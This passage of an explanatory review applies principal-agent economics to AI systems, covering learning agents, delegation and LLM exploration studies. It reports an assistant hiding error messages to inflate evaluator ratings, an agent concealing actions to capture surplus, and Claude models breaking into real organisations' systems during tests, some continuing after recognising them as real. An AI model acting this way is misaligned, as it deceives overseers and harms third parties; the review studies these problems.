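The principal may not need to know what the agent believes if she knows that it learns well. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is how much less it earned than it would have by taking the best fixed action throughout. It is a no-regret learner if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The greedy agent in the two-action example isn't a no-regret learner, because always taking A would have earned it 30 more in every round. A no-regret learner has to try every action often enough to notice such a difference. One common method, *ε*-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one.

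Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, compare what a principal earns from such a learner with *U*\*, the most she could earn from an agent that always responds perfectly. If the learner's total regret is Reg(*T*), she can get an average of at least

*U*\* − constant × √(Reg(*T*)/*T*)

She can do this with one fixed strategy, and she only has to know a limit on the regret, not how the agent learns.

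The square root arises because the principal has to leave a margin for error in the bonus. Suppose again that the agent cares only about its pay and A's extra cost of 10. With correct beliefs, it takes A for a bonus of 25, and she earns 60. But at 25 the agent nets the same from A and B, so a learner could take B every time without any regret. At 28, the agent nets 1.2 more from A than from B. If its average regret is at most 0.1, it takes B in at most one round in twelve, and she earns at least 55.2. If its average regret is at most 0.001, she can cut the bonus to 25.3 and earn at least 59.5. Regret has fallen by a factor of 100, but her shortfall from 60 by only a factor of ten.

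A principal can exploit a weakness in no-regret learning. In the earlier example, the agent could do nothing, make a middling effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. Middling effort earned the principal 7 with probability 1/2, high effort earned her 7 with probability 5/6, and both earned her 1 otherwise. Her best contract paid the agent 3 for a result of 7 and left her 3.5 on average. Now suppose that each round the agent takes whichever action would have earned it the most so far, and breaks ties in the principal's favor.

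| | Rounds 1–100 | Rounds 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the higher result | 3 | 0 |
| What the agent does | High effort | Middling effort |
| Agent's average net pay | 0.5 | −1 |
| Principal's average earnings | 3.5 | 4 |

After 100 rounds, middling effort has a cumulative payoff of 50, and it takes 50 unpaid rounds to bring this down to zero. The principal therefore averages about 3.67 per round, more than under any fixed contract. The agent's net payoff over all 150 rounds is zero, but no fixed action would have done better, so the agent has no regret.

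The agent would still have gained 50 by doing nothing each time it made a middling effort. Swap regret measures such missed gains. For each action, it counts how much the agent could have gained by switching to one other action in every round where it took that action, and it adds up these gains. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret shrinks towards zero. Lin and Chen prove that a principal facing such a learner can't average more than *U*\* plus a constant times SReg(*T*)/*T*, where SReg(*T*) is the learner's total swap regret, even if she knows its algorithm and keeps changing her strategy. This limit applies only if the agent has no private information. They also prove that some learners with no regret but high swap regret, like the one in the table, can leave her with significantly more than *U*\*.

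*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops the assumption that the principal knows the probabilities. The principal and agent have no common prior, and the facts that matter in each round can follow any sequence. The principal makes calibrated forecasts of these facts and acts as though the agent believed them too. If the agent meets a strengthened version of the no-swap-regret condition, the principal's regret also shrinks towards zero, at least when the agent knows no more than the principal does.

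Their bound grows exponentially with the number of possible states of the world. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) reduces this to linear growth by requiring the forecasts to be unbiased only in the situations that affect someone's choice. In both models, the two sides learn the true state after every round, whatever the agent did. A regulator in these models would learn whether a drug works even after rejecting it. Both models therefore lack the main obstacle in the two-action example, where the agent learns about A only by taking it.

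### When can she stop?

After the agent's first success with A, it is too early for the principal to withdraw her support completely, because a single failure would return the agent's estimate to 0.45 and send it back to B. If she withdraws then, a greedy agent has a 1/4 chance of later abandoning A, compared with 1/64 if she waits until successes outnumber failures by three. Leaving the offer open costs her little, since she pays only if the agent loses confidence.

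A principal who guides agents by recommendation can also eventually stop adjusting her recommendations to get agents to follow them. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* describes a two-phase plan, based on earlier work on actions whose results are independent. The principal first collects a modest number of results from each action, using recommendations that agents are willing to follow. She then switches to Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that draws a possible value for each action from her current beliefs and recommends the action with the highest draw. Thompson sampling still explores, but by then the agents have good enough reason to follow it without any adjustment.

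An open offer is less safe if the agent thinks strategically. The subsidy for A rises from 5 to 21 after a failure, so an agent that could hide its successes would earn more by seeming unconvinced. Shi, Xu and colleagues point out in *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* that almost all earlier studies of paid exploration assume shortsighted agents who soon leave. With a longer-lived agent, the principal should base the subsidy on results she can see herself, or fix the total in advance.

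She should also limit the subsidies in case she is the one who is wrong about A. Suppose she stops paying once failures outnumber successes by three. If A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, she will wrongly give up on it in only one case in 64. If it succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, she will reach the limit after five trials on average. By then she will have spent about 75 on subsidies and lost about 150 by having the agent take A instead of B. Without a limit, she would go on losing nearly 60 in almost every round.

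## What changes when the agent knows more?

When the agent knows the outcome distributions and the principal doesn't, its beliefs about them contain no error for her to correct, and teaching it her own can only make its choices worse. If we swap the two parties' beliefs in the two-action example, the agent knows that A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while the principal assigns probability 5/12 to that rate and 7/12 to a rate of 20 per cent. They still share the same objective.

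The agent takes A, which is worth 70. The principal values A at 35 and B at 40, so she thinks the agent's choice has lost her 5. If she persuades the agent to adopt her estimate, it will switch to B and she will lose 30 on average each time. A fine of more than 30 for taking A would have the same effect. The results can also mislead her, because even a good A fails one time in five. If the first trial fails, her estimate of A's chance of success drops from 0.45 to 0.29, which gives her more reason to penalise a choice that was right.

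The principal does better if she treats the agent's choice as evidence. If she is sure that the agent knows A's success rate and shares her objective, she can conclude from its choice of A that A is good, because it would otherwise have chosen B. Before she sees the choice, she should expect 5/12 × 70 + 7/12 × 40 = 52.5 from delegating and 40 from ordering B.

She may also suspect that the agent would take A regardless, perhaps because A's supplier pays it a commission. If she thinks the agent is loyal with probability *q*, delegating is worth 52.5*q* + 35(1 − *q*). This exceeds 40 when *q* is above 2/7, so delegating can be right even if she thinks the agent is probably disloyal.

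### Ratings from someone who sees only part of the outcome

A principal who trains an agent on her ratings can build her misjudgements into its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare samples of an AI system's work, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to maximize that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal account of what happens when those people see only part of what the system did. Previous theory had assumed they saw everything.

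In one model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and tends to prefer the sample with the higher expected value under that belief. With enough comparisons, training then favours whatever looks best to her. For example, an AI assistant that installs software can hide the error messages from her.

Suppose a working installation is worth 100. When the evaluator sees a log without errors, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation works. When she sees an error, she knows the installation failed.

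| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs carefully, works 70% of the time, shows errors | 70 | 63 |
| Installs carelessly, works 50% of the time, hides errors | 50 | 90 |
| Installs carefully and adds a detailed proof of success, at a cost of 5 | 65 | 65 |

Training on her ratings favours the careless method. If the assistant could not hide errors, training would favour the detailed proof, although she would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both by the evaluator's errors, so either can occur without the assistant intending to deceive anyone.

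They prove that if training produces a policy that is worse than the truly best one, it must show at least one of these problems, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is worth less must involve more overestimation or less underestimation.

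The evaluator's mistake here is a false belief about outcomes. If she knew that the careless method always leaves a clean log and works half the time, she would rate its logs at 50. Lang and colleagues confirm that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would give correct feedback on average, but they consider this unrealistic. They also study a program that is given an accurate description of what the evaluator can see and what she infers from it, and corrects for both. This sometimes recovers her true values, but in other cases several sets of values fit her ratings equally well, and choosing the wrong one can lead to very bad outcomes.

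### When is it rational to delegate?

The principal can ask whether she expects to do better by leaving the decision to the agent, instead of judging each action. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for principals and agents who both maximize expected value. The answer depends on how many decisions she wants to hand over.

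If the principal and agent have the same values, the principal should leave every possible decision to the agent only if she totally trusts it, a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from work by Dorst and others. Total trust means that for any quantity and any threshold, if she learned that the agent expected the quantity to be at least that high, she would expect the same.

This condition is demanding. A forecaster might be right 80 per cent of the time but always claim to be 99 per cent sure. The principal should let him choose a side in an even bet on rain. But suppose he is 99 per cent sure of rain, and someone offers a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 20 if it doesn't. He expects to gain 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79 and accepts, while the principal should expect to lose 4 − 0.8 = 3.2.

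If the agent's values may also differ from the principal's, leaving every decision to the agent requires near-perfect alignment. Whenever the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values, and for a sufficiently rich range of acts.

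The principal can tolerate more disagreement when the range of decisions is narrower. In one example, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, and someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent always knows whether it will rain but is so underconfident that it puts the chance at 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when rain is impossible. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, it buys the bet only when it will rain. At any other price it does what she would have done alone, so she never loses by delegating. She would still disagree with it at a price of 0.9, because it refuses the bet even when rain is certain.

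She can also accept an agent with different values if its information helps her more than the difference in values hurts her. In another example, a box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 with equal probability. The average is −12.5, so Alice would leave it closed. Bob can first rule out one amount that isn't in the box. But he weighs amounts by their square roots, so −400 counts as −20 and 225 as 15. He opens the box if the remaining amounts average above zero on this scale.

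| Amount Bob rules out | What Alice would do with his information | What Bob does |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | Open | Open |
| 25 | Leave closed | Open |
| 100 | Leave closed | Leave closed |
| 225 | Leave closed | Leave closed |

Bob earns Alice about 22.9 on average. An agent with his information and her values would earn her 29.2, so his different values cost her 6.3, but he is still better than no agent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate to him even if she pays him a fee of 50. They reach that conclusion because their scoring method counts avoided losses as gains, and the fee makes those losses look larger. To maximize her expected money, she should hire him only if his fee is below 22.9.

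An agent may also face different decisions than the principal would, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Suppose Alice can reach three boxes with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67, and Bob can reach these and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Each gets one of their boxes at random and can either open it or leave it closed and earn nothing. Alice then earns 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9, even though they have identical beliefs and values. She would gain by delegating to him for any fee below 1.23. But greater reach can also bring worse options, as when an automated trader can make bets that its owner could not.

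### Limiting an AI that may be misaligned

These comparisons require the principal to assign probabilities to the agent's beliefs and values. Fudenberg and Liang consider a designer who can't do this. She has to decide which patients to treat, and an AI has far better information than she does about who will benefit. It may share her objective or have the exact opposite one, in which case better information makes it more harmful.

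Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows only the success rate in each broad group, such as an age group. She has two ways to limit the AI:

- She fixes the number of patients it treats in each group, and the AI chooses which ones.
- She restricts its inputs, so that no set of patients it can pick out has a success rate outside limits she has chosen.

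She then judges each design by a weighted average of its best case and its worst case. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its inputs are as useful as her limits allow. In the worst case, it is misaligned and the inputs are as useful as possible for doing harm.

Take a group of 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit, and a cautious designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8.

| Limit on success rates the AI can detect | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
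|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No limit | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Never above 2/3 | 600 | +200 | −200 | −50 |
| Never below 1/3 | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

If the AI's inputs aren't limited and it must treat 400 patients, an aligned AI treats exactly the 400 who would benefit, and a misaligned one treats 400 of the 500 who wouldn't. Fixing the number treated helps a little, because a misaligned AI would otherwise treat all 500. But it can't by itself improve the trade-off between the best and worst cases, because each additional patient treated adds one who benefits if the AI is aligned and one who doesn't if it is misaligned.

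Setting a lower limit of 1/3 does improve it, and is the best design for this designer. An aligned AI can still find 150 patients who are certain to benefit, which leaves 250 beneficiaries among the other 750, exactly 1/3. At worst, a misaligned AI treats 150 patients of whom 50 benefit.

The best limits are asymmetric because she needs the AI only to find the patients in this group who would benefit. Most wouldn't, so without the AI she would treat nobody. An aligned AI doesn't need to know which of the remaining patients are certain not to benefit, because it won't treat them anyway, but a misaligned AI would use that information to choose whom to treat. In a group where most patients would benefit, she would treat everyone by default and need the AI to find those who wouldn't. She should then let it identify those patients, and limit how surely it can identify the ones who would benefit.

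Raising the lower limit still has a drawback, because more beneficiaries have to remain among the untreated patients and the AI can pick out fewer to treat. With a limit of 1/5, the AI can treat 275 patients, but the worst case of −165 brings the weighted average down to zero. With a limit of 2/5, it can treat only about 67, and the weighted average is about 17.

A lower limit can't exceed the group's success rate, so it offers little protection in a group where few patients benefit. The designer should therefore rely on the AI most readily where the success rate is close to 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. The last column follows from their model.

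| Age group | Success rate | Designer uses the AI if she gives the worst case a weight below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

The designer could instead ask the AI for each patient's chance of benefiting and treat everyone whose chance is above 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang show that this is never better for her, because a misaligned AI could then also change how many patients she treats.

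Their worst case may be too severe for a system whose objective is only slightly wrong, and they leave partial alignment to later work. The more practical difficulty is that the designer must guarantee how much the inputs can reveal without knowing how those inputs relate to the benefits of treatment.

### Paying for actions she doesn't know about

A principal may not even know everything the agent can do. Suppose that the agent cares only about its pay and its costs, and that she knows what A does but not what else is possible. She can offer the agent a share *s* of the value it produces. From A, the agent would net 80*s* − 10. It will take an unknown action only if it nets at least as much, so the expected value of that action must be at least 80 − 10/*s*. The principal therefore keeps at least

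(1 − *s*) × (80 − 10/*s*)

The principal's guarantee is about 33.4 when the agent's share is 35 per cent, close to the highest she can get. It falls to 30 when the share is 25 per cent, just enough to make the agent prefer A to B.

The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that, very generally, no contract guarantees such a principal more than the best fixed share does. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, extends this to a principal who hires one agent after another and sees what each does. Liu finds that the principal still can't do better than offering a fixed share in each period, even by using more complicated contracts to discover new actions.

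What the principal learns can change the size of the share she offers, however. Liu shows this for two periods and one known action. If the second agent has all the first agent's actions and may have new ones, the principal should offer the first agent a larger share than she would in a single period, because a larger share makes valuable actions less likely to stay hidden. If both agents have the same actions, she should offer a smaller share. In that case, the first agent's choice also shows that certain actions that would have paid it more don't exist, so she can safely reuse its contract.

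Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study a principal who, unlike this one, doesn't know that her list of actions may be incomplete. Suppose the agent hides B and convinces her that it can only do nothing or take A at a cost of 79. She offers a bonus of 98.75 and expects to keep 1. The agent takes A at its real cost of 10 and nets 69. If she had known about B and the real cost of A, she would have offered a bonus of 25 and kept 60.

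Deng and Li prove that an agent can take the entire surplus in this way if the principal can't verify its costs. Even if she can verify them, the agent can secure at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the largest possible surplus by showing her only some of what it can do and deliberately wasting effort where this makes an action look costly.

### Learning from an agent that hides what it knows

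A principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can try to learn from its behaviour, but this gives the agent a reason to mislead her. Suppose a contractor reports whether each job is easy or hard, and the principal sets the deadline accordingly. If she uses his reports to plan later deadlines, he may call easy jobs hard now to get more time on future jobs.

In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) analyse an extreme case of this problem, in which the agent knows everything about the task, including the principal's learning algorithm. The principal sees only the agent's reports and her own rewards, and doesn't know at first how her rewards depend on her actions and the agent's.

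Their main device is delay. She waits for some number of rounds, *d*, before she lets a report affect her decisions. If the agent gives each round a fraction *γ* of the previous round's weight, and its reward in any round is between −1 and 1, the most it will sacrifice now to influence her later is

2*γ*^*d*/(1 − *γ*)

For *γ* = 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds reduces this to about 0.1, and a delay of 100 rounds to about 0.0005. The agent then does almost exactly what is best for it in the current round, so its reports reveal what it wants.

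In each round, the principal announces how she will respond to each possible report. By varying these responses and noting where the agent's reports change, she can narrow down its preferences with a binary search like the one Scheid and colleagues use for payments. She then considers only responses that would keep the agent honest even under pessimistic estimates of its preferences, and chooses the ones that look best under optimistic estimates of her own rewards.

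Wu and colleagues prove that the principal's total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best she could do if she knew all the rewards and the agent cared only about the current round. The method requires the agent to be less patient than she is. For *γ* = 0.99, she would need a delay of about 760 rounds to reduce the agent's largest sacrifice to 0.1.

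### Can it help to disagree?

An agent may start out knowing no more than the principal but be able to gather information more easily. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that the principal can then gain from choosing an agent whose prior differs from her own.

In the simplest example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them, and the wrong one is worth 0. The president thinks R is right with probability 0.7. The minister can study the question and learn which policy is right, but he bears the cost himself.

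A minister who shares her belief would be right 70 per cent of the time without studying, so he would study only if it cost him less than 0.3. One who thought the policies equally likely to be right would study at any cost up to 0.5. If studying costs 0.4, she should appoint the undecided minister, who will study and find the right policy, rather than the one who agrees with her and will choose R without studying.

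In their full model, the minister also chooses what to study and how thoroughly. The cost depends on how much the study reduces his uncertainty. A minister who leans towards R then mostly makes sure that he won't miss R when it is right, and takes less care over L. The president therefore wants someone less certain than she is who still leans the same way. If she gives R a probability of *p*, the best prior for her minister is

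√*p*/(√*p* + √(1 − *p*))

whatever the cost of learning. For *p* = 0.7 this is about 0.6. The table shows what happens at one particular cost.

| Minister's prior for R | Chooses R when R is right | Chooses L when L is right | President's estimate of his overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 95% | 60% |

If the president persuaded the second minister to share her belief, he would study less, and by her estimate his accuracy would fall from 82 to 80 per cent. But too much disagreement does more harm than good. She would do better to choose R herself, and be right 70 per cent of the time, than to appoint the minister in the last row.

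Ilinov and colleagues find that, in their model, a principal does as well by choosing the right minister as by paying a minister extra for one of the policies, and the choice costs her nothing. This requires that she can observe the ministers' beliefs and doesn't pay for their studies. If she had to pay for the extra study, she might prefer a minister who agreed with her.

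## Where does the gap appear in current AI systems?

Some current AI agents settle on an action too early, as the theory of greedy learning predicts, and some act on false expectations from their training or instructions. Most of the evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. A developer turns an LLM into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out the actions the LLM writes and adds the results to its prompt, the text it continues.

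### Do LLM agents explore enough?

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models on a bandit task with ten buttons and 50 rounds. The researchers knew each button's average reward, but the models were given only the results so far and instructions to maximize the total reward. The two larger models tried 6.5 of the ten buttons on average, and the smallest tried four. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten rounds. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

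A model that leaves buttons untried may expect little from them, or it may not be trying to maximize total reward. In one experiment that helps separate these explanations, the agent began by trying every button once, and the largest model then did almost as well as a standard bandit algorithm. It chose well once it had a result for every button, so its objective doesn't seem to have been the problem.

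The standard algorithm, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each action the score

average result so far + *C* × √(ln *t*/*n*)

and takes the action with the highest score. Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times it has taken that action, and *C* sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. An untried action comes before all others.

Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest model to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58 per cent in the paper's results, 64 per cent in its introduction). The model had calculated the scores correctly, so a false belief about them can't explain these choices.

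Training can make an agent explore more. After reinforcement learning on bandit tasks, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new button raised that share from 50 to 70 per cent.

But training can also teach an agent to stop exploring too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandits with five actions. The table covers 64 test runs of 300 rounds each for the larger of their two models. The last column counts the runs in which the agent never took the best action after round 150.

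| Agent | Rounds in which it took the best action | Runs that abandoned the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 72% | 16 |
| UCB algorithm | 81% | 3 |
| Model before training | 63% | 0 |
| Model trained on the task's own rewards | 80% | 3 |
| Model trained on worked examples of UCB | 81% | 4 |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 86% | 6 |

Training raised the model's average results to UCB's level or above, but the model now ended some runs having abandoned the best action. The counts are small, and the last model differs from UCB by only three runs.

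The last model's written reasoning nearly always used a formula like UCB's, but with ln(*n* + 1) in place of ln *t*. If an agent has tried an action twice and *C* is 0.5, UCB gives the action a bonus of 0.54 in round 10 and 0.84 in round 300, and the bonus keeps growing until the agent tries the action again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so after two bad results the agent may never try the action again. Chen and colleagues explain that in later rounds, UCB itself mostly takes the action with the highest average. A model can therefore earn most of the reward for imitation by always taking the action with the highest average.

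Gemma2 and Qwen2.5 are small models from 2024. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on three search tasks. In one, the agent looks for the highest reward in a hidden tree, where some branches start well but level off, and others start badly but end higher. Only the best reward it finds counts, so a poor try does no harm beyond using up a query. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward that was 58 per cent of the maximum. A few lines of code that picked branches at random, favouring those that had given high rewards, reached 94 per cent. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 per cent and the code reached 97 per cent.

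GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode, but reasoning didn't help the smaller GPT-5 mini, which reached 67 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. JafariRaviz and colleagues got better results from the models by splitting the same number of queries among several separate runs. They prove that splitting queries this way can't improve an optimal search, so the models weren't searching optimally.

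Models released since then still explore badly in some settings. In *Explore or Confirm?*, a preprint from the company Xstendyl, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 measurements each to find a good candidate in a simulated laboratory. Only 7 per cent of the 160,000 candidates worked at all. Each measurement was typically off by about 7 per cent, so a high one could be luck. The researchers knew every candidate's true value, while the models knew only one working candidate and their own measurements.

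| Agent | Measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule that tries neighbours of its best candidate | 24% | 7.87 |

The best candidate had a value of 8.76. Three of the models used most of their measurements to repeat old ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the simple rule but often chose a candidate because of one lucky reading.

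Karim and Keon then gave the three heavy re-testers different kinds of help. Neither a summary of their own readings nor a note explaining how candidates get their values and where working ones tend to be changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three. If false beliefs about the candidates had been the main cause, the note should have helped more. The models seem instead to have run out of new candidates to suggest, which can't happen in the two-action example because the agent knows all its options. All five models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

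### Expectations carried over from training

An LLM brings expectations from its training text to a new task. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested these expectations by changing only the names of the actions. In one version, an agent chooses between three fields that always yield 75, 50 and 25. Sometimes the best field is called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and sometimes the two names are swapped. In another version, the agent recommends clothes, and the names describe items that suit the customer well or badly.

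The table shows each model's regret, on a scale where 0 means it always took the best action and 1 means it always took the worst. UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

| Task and names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, random letters and digits | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Fields, correct ranks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Fields, swapped ranks | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
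| Clothes, helpful descriptions | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes, misleading descriptions | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the two-action example. The researchers know the true rewards, and the model has the same instructions and rewards whatever the fields are called, so only the names can explain the difference. Trying each field once would reveal the true rewards, but an agent that tries "Highest" and gets 25 sees nothing to contradict the name, because it doesn't know that another field yields 75.

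The models' expectations seem to matter, although a model that favored attractive words regardless of what it expected from them would make the same mistake. When Austin and colleagues made all the rewards negative, an agent could recognize a bad result even if it had seen no others, and the models explored much more.

The researchers also warned the models that names might be misleading. The warning usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely. They ran each version only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

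Training a model on one task can also damage its performance on another without giving it a false expectation. One of Chen and colleagues' models learned from worked examples in which every reward was 0 or 1. When it was later given negative rewards, it made systematic mistakes in simple arithmetic and often ignored its own calculations. The version rewarded for matching UCB's choices handled negative rewards much better.

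### Do agents look for missing facts?

An agent may also have false beliefs because its prompt leaves out a fact about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents often fail to discover such facts, and that this limits their understanding more than poor recall does. It attributes the failure to developers optimizing agents to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which gave agents 100 steps to explore without a task, also suggests that training agents to complete tasks narrows their exploration.

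Agents can also overlook a fact that they have found. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted a solution to the task where the agent might come across it. A second AI model then read the cases in which an agent found the solution but didn't use it. In over 96 per cent of these cases on SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. The agents ignored the solution because they didn't treat it as relevant, not because they suspected a trap. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent will use a fact it has been shown.

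These findings concern what agents look for and notice, not whether they ask the principal for facts they lack. In the two-action example, the truth about A is worth 12.5 to the agent, so it should ask if it would lose less than that by asking. But an agent already certain of its estimate would see no reason to ask.

### Three breaches during safety tests

A prompt can also state something false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three of the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt said that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between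 Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection at the time.

At the start, the principal and the agent shared a false belief that the agent had got from the principal, so there was no knowledge gap on this point. A gap opened during the runs, when the models encountered evidence that the evaluators hadn't seen. The earliest incidents date from April, but the company didn't find them until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

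| Model | Runs | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Part of the exercise, then real | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Possibly real, then a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | A simulation for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

The internal model falsely believed that its target was not real. Once evidence corrected this belief, the model acted as the evaluators wanted, although Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner.

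Mythos 5 also had a false belief, but kept it despite contrary evidence. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack, and wrong, if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the genuine authorities vouching for the security of its connections. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. Perhaps its training data ended earlier, and its expectation of an earlier date was also carried over from training. It interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the exercise.

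Opus 4.7 is harder to classify because, once it recognized that the systems were real, it no longer had a false belief about what it was attacking. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is a mistake about what the evaluators wanted. Anthropic gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognized a real system and carried on, but describes such reasoning in only two. The other two runs could also reflect an objective that put the task above the harm. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, carrying on was a mistake if the model thought it had permission, and misalignment if it knew that it didn't.

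A false belief is also a weaker excuse when the possible harm is large. Suppose finding the hidden information is worth 1 and attacking a real organisation is worth −1,000. For a model that is 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation, the attack has an expected value of 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9. A model that shared the evaluators' objective would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure before going ahead. Anthropic similarly concludes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

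The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and reports no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own. This assessment is plausible for two of the three models, but the company built the models and ran the tests itself. It was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it published the account.

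A controlled test could better distinguish the explanations. Evaluators could seal the environment properly, tell the model that the internet connection is real, and see whether it still attacks targets outside the exercise. Anthropic thinks telling the models about the connection might have changed what they did, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

### When the principal is also an AI

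In some systems, one AI agent divides a task among others and combines their results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervising agent is a principal in the economic sense. Part of their case is that it can't know everything its agents know:

- Each agent has its own instructions and tools, and sees things that the others don't.
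- An LLM can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so a supervising LLM can't take in everything that all its agents have read and written.
- A human supervisor might need longer to check the work than to do it.
- An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it really reached its decision.

The position paper has no experiments, but its claim that information will be unequal is convincing because these are ordinary features of such systems. The last item also weakens the evidence about the Claude models, since what they believed has to be inferred largely from their written reasoning.

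Unequal information can do harm even when an agent's incentives match the principal's and it reports truthfully, because the principal may know something the agent doesn't. Suppose a supervisor has read that a customer's server restarts at midnight, and an agent that hasn't read this starts a two-hour job at 11 pm. The agent wants the job to finish and will report truthfully that it failed, but the report comes too late. Rauba and colleagues overlook such cases when they say that unequal information does no harm under these conditions. LaCroix argues that in the economic case, too, identical incentives aren't enough to prevent the problem.

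The supervisor can also have false beliefs about its agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an LLM supervisor chose which of two other LLM agents to delegate to in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the supervisor usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. The supervisor learned too little about the other agent to discover its mistake, so the outcome was poor even without a conflict of interest.

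### Where the economic model fits badly

Pay has no direct counterpart for an LLM. Rauba and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a contract with an LLM would be, and suggest treating the model's release to users as the point where it enters one. An employee weighs a bonus against the effort of the work before deciding what to do, whereas a training reward follows the behaviour and makes it more likely next time. The model needn't expect or want the reward.

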